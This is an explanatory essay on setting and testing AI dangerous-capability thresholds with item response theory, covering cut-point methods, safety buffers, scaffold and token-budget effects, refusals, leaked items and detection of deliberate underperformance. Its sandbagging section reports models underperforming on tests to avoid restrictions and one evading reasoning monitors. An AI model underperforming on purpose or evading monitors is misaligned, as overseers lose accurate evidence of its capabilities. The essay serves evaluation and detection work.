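Examiners of nurses or pilots also have to turn a phrase such as "competent to practise" into a number. In the Angoff method, a panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate who only just deserves to pass. For each item, each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. Adding up the estimates gives this candidate's expected score, which becomes the pass mark.

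Item response theory can convert that score into a cut point. Suppose a test has four items with a = 2 and difficulties of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and an expert gives the borderline candidate chances of 80%, 70%, 60% and 40%, for an expected score of 2.5. Under the 2PL, that expected score corresponds to an ability of about 1.6, which is the cut point. A second expert who gives chances ten percentage points higher on every item would put it at about 1.9, and few people could say with confidence which expert is right.

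In the bookmark method, the panel gets a booklet of items ordered from easiest to hardest and marks the last item that a borderline candidate would probably pass. "Probably" usually means two times in three. Odds of 2 to 1 require an ability of ln 2 / a above the item's difficulty, so the cut point is

θc = b + 0.69/a

If the panel marks an item with b = 1.5, the cut is 2.2 for a flat item with a = 1 and 1.7 for a steep one with a = 3. If examiners had defined "probably" as 80%, the cuts would be 2.9 and 2.0. Steep items are useful here because their cuts depend less on the choice of definition.

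Both methods rely on experts who know what a borderline candidate is like. An experienced nurse has worked with many new nurses, some barely competent, but nobody has comparable experience with a model that is barely able to help an undergraduate make a weapon. The panel would also have to judge both what a model that passes an item could tell someone and whether that person would then succeed. Panels could still be worth convening, because the spread of the experts' answers would give a first estimate of how uncertain the cut is. That estimate would probably be too low, since experts can share a mistaken view.

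### Evidence that could replace the borderline candidate

The easiest substitute is an expert baseline, which places the cut point at the score of human specialists, as Anthropic does on its virology exam. However, a model that matches experts on test tasks may still be far from able to do their jobs. In one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, making a piece of code 300 times faster counted as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster, and it exceeded the top human thresholds across the whole set of tasks. Yet Anthropic's staff, who used the model every day, concluded that it wasn't close to replacing their researchers, especially senior ones. A cut point at the expert baseline would have been much too low for the threshold of replacing researchers.

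Uplift trials match the wording of the thresholds more closely. A developer could run trials with several models of different ability, plot uplift against θ, and find the ability at which uplift reaches a level it considers significant. The trials would need to be large. Suppose 20% of 50 people succeed without a model and 40% of another 50 succeed with one. The standard error of the 20-point difference is about 9 points. If uplift rises by 20 points per unit of ability, the estimate of the danger threshold from this one trial has a standard error of about 0.45 units. That figure excludes any error in the slope and uncertainty about whether volunteers in a trial resemble real attackers.

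A trial can also fail to locate the threshold at all. In Anthropic's trial on planning a catastrophic biological scenario, no participant helped by Mythos Preview produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. This suggests that the model was below the threshold, but when every participant fails, developers can't tell how far below it the model is.

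Developers could also work backwards from models they have already judged. If the strongest model judged to be below a threshold has an ability of 1.2 and the weakest judged to be above it has 2.0, the cut should be somewhere between. Treating every point in that range as equally likely gives a standard deviation of 0.23, which is smaller than most trials could achieve. But this depends on the labels being right, and developers often apply them as a precaution. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered it hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1 and applied strong safeguards anyway. In its summary for Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities, but its detailed conclusion was only that the model "may cross" the threshold. Precautionary labels put the cut too low, which leads to false alarms. They also add no independent evidence, because the new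 test would reproduce the judgement behind the old labels.

### Levels read from success rates

Irregular's method doesn't require a fitted ability scale. Testers sort their tasks by difficulty level and run each task several times. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a preset value.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80%, 45%, 15% and 5% of attempts at levels 1 to 4. If we draw straight lines between these points, the model's capability level is 3.5 at a preset rate of 10% and about 1.9 at 50%. Under the 2PL, the gap between those two rates is 2.2/a units of difficulty. A low preset rate makes sense when attackers can try repeatedly, but testers must use the same rate when they decide which level is dangerous.

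Irregular leaves the decision of where to set the threshold to threat modelling, a separate analysis of what an attacker would need. An attacker can usually carry out a threat through several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum levels. A model poses the threat if it meets all the minimums in any one combination. For example, one attack might require either level 3 at deceiving employees plus level 2 at moving through a network, or level 4 at writing exploits. A single cut point on a single hacking scale can't represent this rule, which is another reason to give each skill its own cut point.

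This makes the cut point easier to debate, because specialists can discuss whether level 2 is enough to move through a corporate network. Setting it still requires judgement, and if the difficulty levels are only expert opinions, errors in them directly affect the result.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The nearest real uses of item response theory in threshold decisions treat a whole benchmark as one item. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Its formula closely resembles the 2PL:

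expected benchmark score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Each "item" is a benchmark, scored between 0 and 1 rather than as pass or fail. Because every benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, models tested on different benchmarks can still be placed on the same scale.

A benchmark's slope is a poor guide to the slopes of its items. Suppose a benchmark's items all have a = 3, with difficulties that have a standard deviation of 1. The benchmark's score then rises with a slope of only about 1.5, because models pass the items at different points along the scale. A flat benchmark may contain many steep items, but testers can't use the index to find them.

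For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built an internal version of the ECI, called the AECI. Anthropic used results from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks linked the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

Anthropic didn't mark a danger point on this scale. It used the index to look for acceleration, since its threshold for AI research depends partly on the rate of progress.

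1. Take the best AECI score of each Anthropic model that advanced the company's frontier.
2. Choose a breakpoint in time and fit one straight line before it and another after it.
3. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.
4. Repeat with two other breakpoints.

The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Taken alone, most of that range would suggest that progress had at least doubled. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, and gave four reasons:

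- Interviews with the people involved indicated that the gains came from human research, without significant AI help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but said it could least substantiate it publicly.
- The slope reflected work done with earlier models, so it couldn't show what Mythos Preview would contribute.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress this way would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
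- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own turned out, on inspection, to be smaller or different.

The most important factor was a qualitative judgement, based on daily use, that the model couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

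Anthropic meant to use the index to rule out acceleration. If capabilities weren't accelerating, AI couldn't be speeding up their progress by much, and Anthropic wouldn't need to investigate further. Once the trend bent upward, Anthropic couldn't use the index to determine why. The index score for Mythos Preview was also imprecise, because most benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the score. It checked whether the result was stable by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index as it would have stood at each earlier release.

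Another weakness of a ratio of slopes is that it changes when only the top of the scale is stretched, though not when every score is doubled. The claim that progress doubled therefore depends on whether the logistic formula gives equal steps of real capability the same length everywhere on the scale, which benchmark scores alone can't establish.

Anthropic has kept the index as an input for later models, and Epoch AI's index has also been part of the outside evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. That is much better evidence about the rate than the three breakpoints gave in April, but a hacking or virology threshold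 would need a position on a scale, which a rate does not provide.

### A scale for hacking

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) builds such a scale for hacking, the Cyber-ECI, from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to exploit known software flaws. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

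Some observers had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at hacking. The confusion arose partly because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks used for the comparison were also nearly saturated, meaning that both models scored close to the maximum. Saturation can hide a large difference in ability. Under the 2PL, two models with abilities of 2 and 3 would score 98.9% and 99.8% on a benchmark with a difficulty of −1 and a slope of 1.5, but 32% and 68% on one with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.5. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 became clear only after researchers released harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

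A benchmark can begin to saturate at scores well below 100%. In ExploitGym, models try to use 898 real software flaws to run code of their choice, but its creators estimated that this is possible for 60–70% of the flaws. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, and found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. If a tester assumed a ceiling of 100%, a model that had solved every solvable task would appear to be not far above the benchmark's midpoint.

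The scale covers only part of hacking. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, and other evidence about this ability was mixed. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose steeply after Mythos Preview's release, but so did spending on finding them. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

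The Cyber-ECI has no cut point either. "Seven months ahead of trend" compares a model with other models, and the trend might have been far below the danger threshold or already above it.

### Adding the errors together

A tester needs to know the distance between a model's ability and the cut point, and both are uncertain. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the distance is

√(error in ability² + error in cut²)

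Suppose the kinds of evidence above locate the cut with a standard error of 0.5, and the test measures the model's ability with a standard error of 0.25. The combined standard error is √(0.25² + 0.5²), or about 0.56. The figure of 0.25 is realistic, because if frontier ability rises by one unit a year, the Cyber-ECI's interval of 3 to 13 months corresponds to a standard error of about that size.

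| Error in the cut | Error in ability | Combined error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Halving the error in ability would take about 28 items instead of 7, all with a = 3 and difficulty at the estimated cut, and would lower the combined error only from 0.56 to 0.52. Halving the error in the cut would lower it to 0.35. At this point, a developer should spend money on uplift trials before more or steeper items.

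A tester who ignores the error in the cut will be far too confident that a model is below it. Suppose a model's estimated ability is 0.5 below the estimated cut. If the cut were exact, the chance that the model is really above it would be about 2%. Accounting for the error in both estimates raises that chance to 19%. Both figures assume normal errors and no other information about the model. To keep the chance to 5%, the tester would need an estimate at least 0.92 below the cut, rather than the 0.41 that would be enough if the cut were exact.

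Testing more models doesn't average out an error in where the threshold is placed. If a developer sets the threshold one unit too high, it will wrongly clear every model between the true threshold and its own, and each new result will seem to agree with the previous ones.

### Safety buffers

Because of these errors, and because safeguards take time to build, a developer shouldn't wait until a model's estimated ability reaches the cut. It needs a safety buffer, which is a distance below the cut at which it starts to act. A simple formula is

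buffer = rT + 1.64σ

where r is how fast frontier ability rises per year, T is the time in years needed to run the next test and prepare safeguards, and σ is the combined error. The factor 1.64 keeps the risk of acting too late to about 5% if growth is steady. With r = 1, T = 0.5 and σ = 0.56, the buffer is 1.4 units, most of it due to uncertainty about the cut. If ability rises twice as fast, the buffer grows to 1.9.

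Ability doesn't always grow steadily. At one unit a year, a model seven months ahead of trend is about 0.6 units higher than expected, slightly more than the half-unit this formula allows for six months of preparation. A developer relying on the trend would lose its whole preparation time in one release.

Anthropic's first policy measured its buffer in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing power. Developers can scale up training in known steps, so Anthropic tried to test early enough to leave room for a sixfold increase. In October 2024, it replaced this requirement with a more general one to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect results, because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. For one area, Anthropic reported that it hadn't explicitly designed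 its tests to establish the buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions.

An ability scale could make such a buffer easier to define, since it would reflect gains from better scaffolds and training methods as well as from more computing power. The developer would still have to estimate r and σ, and the policy's history suggests this is hard.

### How much warning steep items give

If frontier ability rises by one unit a year, the chance that a frontier model answers an item correctly goes from 10% to 90% in about 53 months when the item's discrimination (a) is 1, 18 months when it is 3, and 5 months when it is 10. If ability rises twice as fast, these times halve.

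If the item's difficulty is at the cut, only the first half of that period gives any warning. An item with a = 3 reaches a 10% pass rate about nine months before the frontier crosses the cut, and an item with a = 10 reaches it less than three months before. A developer that tests a new model every six months could see one model fail all the very steep items and the next pass nearly all of them.

Easier items give more notice, and a tester can space them at regular steps below the cut. The next table compares two tests, each with eight items of a = 3. In the first, every item's difficulty is at the cut. In the second, two items are at the cut, two are 0.5 units below it, two are 1 unit below and two are 1.5 units below. The table assumes that frontier ability rises by one unit a year, and its standard errors are rough because the tests are so short.

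| Time before the crossing | Average passes, all at the cut | Average passes, ladder | Error in ability, all at the cut | Error in ability, ladder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| 12 months | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0 months | 4.0 | 6.5 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

A year before the model crosses the threshold, it would usually have no passes on the first test. On the ladder, it would pass about three of the eight items, and its score would rise steadily from then on.

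The ladder is less precise at the cut, with an error of 0.35 against 0.24 for a test with every item there. That difference matters if the cut is certain, but if the cut has an error of 0.5, the combined errors are 0.61 and 0.55, so the ladder is only slightly less precise. The ladder also suits thresholds that change. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in April and July 2026 and its threshold for novel weapons in May, and a test with every item at the old cut might have to be rebuilt after each revision. A tester with a ladder could often keep the items and move the cut, provided that some rungs extend above the current one. The lower rungs are also easier to calibrate because existing models can pass them.

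Eight items are too few to predict when models will cross the threshold. If two models are released six months apart and each ability estimate has an error of 0.31, the error in the estimated yearly growth is about 0.9 units, almost as large as the growth. A broad index such as the Cyber-ECI, which draws on many more tasks and models, gives a better estimate of growth, as long as the index and the ladder measure the same skill.

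Some hacking tests already give partial credit within a single task. ExploitBench gives credit for up to 16 capabilities on each of 41 flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, with full credit for running arbitrary code. In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, a model gets half credit for a controlled crash and full credit for running code. Testing several steps in one run saves compute, but the steps depend on each other, so 16 of them give much less information than 16 separate items. A practical test might use partial credit on a few tasks at each level and put a larger share of its independent items near the best estimate of the threshold.

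## What can make a capable model score below the threshold?

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it, but an ability estimate describes only how the model performed with one scaffold, one budget and one set of safeguards. If the setup was weak, or the model refused or held back, the estimate can be far below what an attacker could achieve. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore calls a provider's capability evaluation a lower bound, which others may exceed with a better scaffold or more computing power.

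The 2PL has no term for a weak setup, so any performance lost to one lowers the estimate of the model's ability. Steep items near the cut point are very sensitive to this loss. If an item has discrimination a = 3 and its difficulty equals the model's ability, losing 0.5 units of effective ability lowers the chance of passing from 50% to 18%. With a = 1, the chance falls only to 38%.

The next table applies this to a model half a unit above the cut point. Each item has discrimination a = 3 and difficulty equal to the cut point. As before, the tester flags the model after two net passes and clears it after three net failures.

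| Effective ability lost | Chance of passing each item | Chance that the tester wrongly clears the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 82% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 18% | 95% |

A longer test of less discriminating items with the same tolerated error rates would produce similar errors, because the loss affects every item. But a short test gives the tester less chance to notice a problem, because it can end after three failures that could all come from one broken tool.

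If weak elicitation lowers a model's score, repeating the test in the same setup doesn't help, because the same loss recurs each time. The standard error doesn't include this loss. A developer could add the gain it expects from better elicitation to its safety buffer, but it would first need to know roughly how large that gain is.

### Weak elicitation and the scaffold

Elicitation can affect a model's score more than the model's version does. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR work in which, on certain agentic tasks, elicitation made a much larger difference than model version.

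Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind maps each threshold to a measurable score and uses a low score to argue that a model can't cause severe harm. They acknowledge that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer, and when they test safeguards, they compensate by giving their own attackers extra advantages. Capability testers could do the same with larger budgets and fine-tuning. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, lists fine-tuning and tool use among its elicitation methods, but the assessment found no argument that these efforts would match a real attacker's.

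The scaffold is the part of elicitation with the best public data. Bulut split the ability of each run into effects of the model, the scaffold, and their particular pairing, then estimated how much of the variance in ability came from each.

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| The 35 of those runs where models and scaffolds cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
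| All 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. If a strong run is the only evidence about both its model and its scaffold, we can't tell which made it strong, so the split depends mostly on the fit's assumptions about how models and scaffolds vary. The second row includes only models that ran in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran at least two models. It is more trustworthy but imprecise, since it covers just ten models and ten scaffolds. The interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%. Results are similar on Terminal-Bench, where many more models ran in several scaffolds.

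These shares are compatible with the wide score ranges that *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found on the same leaderboard. A range compares the best scaffold with the worst, while a variance share reflects typical differences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 34% and 63% of the problems depending on which of nine scaffolds it ran in, a range of 30 percentage points. The median range among all models with at least two scaffolds was 16 points. Part of the range isn't due to the scaffold, because repeated submissions of the same model and scaffold also differed, by a median of 5 points.

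Even a 14% share can affect a threshold decision, because a scaffold one standard deviation below average lowers a model's ability by about 0.37 standard deviations. For the model in the first table, this would raise the chance of a missed crossing from 1% to about 20%. With the smaller scaffold effect on Terminal-Bench, the chance would be 11%.

Testers can't correct for this by adding a fixed amount for each scaffold, because the best scaffold depends on the model. An agent built by the company EPAM worked well with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with GPT-4o it solved only 26% of the problems, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. Teams also chose their models and scaffolds together, so these estimates don't isolate the effect of switching scaffolds. A tester should try several scaffolds, including one tuned to the new model, and use the best result. The calibration models need the same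 treatment, or the new model will have an advantage over them. Running every model in one reference scaffold as well would keep comparisons between models fair.

### Too few tokens

A model may also fail because it runs out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at UK AISI, measured how success rises with the token budget. They let models keep working past the usual limits, summarise earlier work when it grew too long, and submit answers repeatedly.

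| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so a model's score at that limit understates what it could do with more. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A fixed token budget may therefore understate ability most in the models closest to a threshold.

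However, a model that reaches the token limit might have failed even with more tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. But its success rate barely changed as the simulated token budget grew, which suggests that it was stuck rather than short of tokens.

Plotting success against tokens used is more informative than counting how often a model hits the token limit. If success is still rising at the largest budget, a tester shouldn't treat a low score as evidence that the model is below the threshold. A task may also be much harder with a limit of 1 million tokens than with 50 million, so its calibrated difficulty applies only at the budget used for calibration.

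### Refusals scored as failures

A model that refuses a task in one setting may still be able to do it. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models three times on each of Cybench's 39 challenges and counted refusals as failures. The last column of the table shows the models' scores recalculated without the refused attempts.

| Model | Refused, out of 117 attempts | Score with refusals as failures | Score on the other attempts |
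| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 66% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | No data |

Luna and Terra are smaller models than Sol but have much higher published scores. The order reverses when refusals are excluded, and Sol passed all 11 attempts that it didn't refuse. Claude Fable 5 refused everything before using any tools, and Kassianik and colleagues point out that its score reflects a policy filter. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards and is available only to trusted partners. A test that scored refusals as failures would place Fable 5 at the bottom of the hacking scale, though the underlying model is one of the most capable available.

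Other benchmarks handle refusals differently. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) leaves refused attempts out of the pass rate, and *PentestEval* (2025) runs them again. Leaving refusals out is better than counting them as failures, but it can still mislead if a model refuses the hardest or most dangerous tasks and attempts the rest. It also leaves little data when a model refuses nearly everything. Kassianik and colleagues detected refusals partly by searching for phrases that express apology or inability, so they may have counted a few genuine failures as refusals. That would make the values in the last column too high.

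When a model refuses an item in a threshold test, the running total should stay the same. If too many items go unanswered, the result is undecided and the tester needs a version of the model without refusal training. Anthropic used such a version for biological tasks when it tested Mythos Preview, according to *Sandbagging*, a summary of the system card.

Safeguards can also lower a score without a visible refusal. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes an example from Anthropic's Fable 5. When the model's system card was published in June 2026, a classifier looked for signs that someone was using the model to develop frontier AI and silently degraded its answers when it found them. An outside tester measuring the model's ability at AI research could have seen only poor answers. Testers therefore need developers to tell them which safeguards are active.

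### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, for example because it expects a high score to bring restrictions. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in test scenarios to avoid losing capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform without being caught by monitors that read its reasoning, at least when OpenAI instructed it to evade them.

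Testers can look for signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's transcripts and in its pattern of passes and failures. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts. To check the pattern of answers, testers can borrow a method from neuropsychologists, who use multiple-choice tests when they suspect that a patient is faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on 40 four-option questions will get about 10 right, and will get 4 or fewer less than 2% of the time. A much lower score than 10 suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. However, this check would have missed the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), which favoured certain answer positions when told to underperform instead of avoiding the right answers.

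Item response theory offers a more general check, called a person-fit statistic, which measures how surprising a model's results are, given its estimated ability. A common version, l_z, takes three steps.

1. Estimate the model's ability, and use it to calculate the chance P of passing each item.
2. Add up ln P for each item the model passed and ln(1 − P) for each item it failed. This is the log-likelihood of the results.
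3. Subtract the value expected for a model of that ability, and divide by the standard deviation.

A very negative l_z means the results fit the 2PL badly. Suppose two models take six equally steep items and each pass three, so they get the same ability estimate.

| Chance of passing at the estimated ability | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | Pass | Fail |
| 90% | Pass | Pass |
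| 70% | Pass | Pass |
| 30% | Fail | Fail |
| 10% | Fail | Fail |
| 5% | Fail | Pass |

The log-likelihood is −1.0 for the first model and −6.9 for the second. Its expected value is −2.3 and its standard deviation is 1.4, so l_z is 0.9 for the first model and −3.3 for the second. The second model failed the easiest item and passed the hardest, so a tester should find out why before trusting its score.

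Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this check on HarmBench, where passing means refusing a harmful request. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item, to one category of harm, or only to items with a trigger phrase. They set the cut-off for l_z so that it would flag 10% of models behaving normally.

| Where the instruction applied | Flagged by person-fit |
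| --- | --- |
| One category | 90% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

Person-fit works poorly when a model changes its behaviour on every item, because the results can look just like those of a model with a different ability. To detect these runs, the researchers re-estimated the model's ability from 40 items and compared the result with its past estimate. That comparison alone caught 84% of them. Flagging a run if it failed either check caught 94–97% of each kind of altered run, but using two checks also makes it more likely that a normal model is wrongly flagged.

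Results would probably be worse in a threshold test. The experiment had only about 30 runs for each kind of instruction, and following the instructions made models refuse more, which raised their HarmBench scores. It therefore shows that person-fit can detect an unusual change in behaviour, but it didn't test models that hide a dangerous skill. A new model also has no past ability estimate. A tester could estimate its ability from earlier training checkpoints or its other benchmark scores, but the model might underperform on those too.

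Most importantly, the researchers prompted these models to behave differently rather than training them to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried several kinds of detection but couldn't reliably tell them from normal models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the underperforming models' full ability. It sometimes improved normal models too, so it is a poor way to prove sandbagging. This is less of a problem for a threshold test, because the tester wants to know what the model can do, whatever held it back before.

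### Why some easy items should stay

Person-fit doesn't work on a test made only of similar items at the cut point. Suppose ten items have the same difficulty and discrimination, and a model passes four. At the best-fitting ability, the model has a 40% chance of passing each item, so every way of passing four is equally likely. The log-likelihood then equals its expected value, and l_z is zero whichever four items the model passes.

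Adding easier items restores the check. With a = 3, a model at the bottom edge of the indifference zone (half a unit below the cut) would pass an item 1.5 units easier than the cut about 95% of the time, and would fail two or more of four such items only about 1% of the time. If a model fails two or more, the tester should investigate before clearing it. The cause might be deliberate underperformance, a refusal or a faulty scaffold. The easier items that give early warning of a crossing can also serve this purpose.

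The tester should keep these easy items out of the sequential test's running total, because under 5% limits a single failure on one of them would clear the model.

### Leaked items

Leaked items cause the opposite error, a false alarm, because a model can pass them from memory. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which models had to name the faulty file in a software project from only a description of the problem. The models were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified but 53% on projects they hadn't seen. The gap suggests that models remember some of the benchmark, although the unfamiliar projects may also have been harder.

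A few leaked items can greatly raise the false-alarm rate of a short test. Suppose a fifth of the items have leaked and the model always passes those. With the rule from the first table, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 25% for a model half a unit below the cut, and from about 0.2% to 9% for a model a full unit below.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability tests, notes that contamination complicates any fixed bank of questions. The problem is worse for a small set of selected items, because two leaked items make up 0.4% of a 500-item benchmark but 20% of a ten-item test. The tester also gives the same ten items to every model, so each item passes through more companies' systems and logs. Developers who see the results may then tune their models on similar tasks, even without meaning to. Such tuning can also cause the test to miss a model that has crossed the threshold.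 If a developer trains a model to refuse or fail those particular tasks, its score will fall even though it may keep the wider skill.

Testers can check for leaked answers by removing what a model needs to solve the task. If a model can give the secret code from a practice server without access to the server, it has almost certainly seen the answer. Kassianik and colleagues ran a similar check on a public set of security investigations and found that some models could give a substantial share of the answers without using tools. Person-fit statistics can also help detect leaks, because a weak model that has memorized the answers to a few hard items will pass them while failing easier ones.

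Keeping the items private is the main way to prevent leaks. Liu and colleagues recommend that organisations draw tasks from their own private code and renew them periodically. Private items can still leak when testers send them to a company's model over the internet, so testers need an agreement that the company won't store the items or train on them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the answer keys. Testers can reduce this problem by asking a few trusted reviewers to check the items before use, and by publishing the items after they are retired.

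Rotation limits how often each item is exposed but requires a steady supply of new ones. Giving ten items to each of 12 models a year and retiring every item after three uses requires 40 new items a year. Calibrating them on 100 models would take 4,000 runs. This is feasible for short questions but very expensive for simulated attacks that last hours. For those, a tester might create variants of a task by changing the software flaw, the network and the secret code. Each variant would still need some calibration, since a small change can make a task much easier or harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists several software benchmarks that use tasks newer than the models' training data, including LiveCodeBench and SWE-rebench. Testers could similarly build hacking tests from newly discovered software flaws, if they run the tests before solutions become public.
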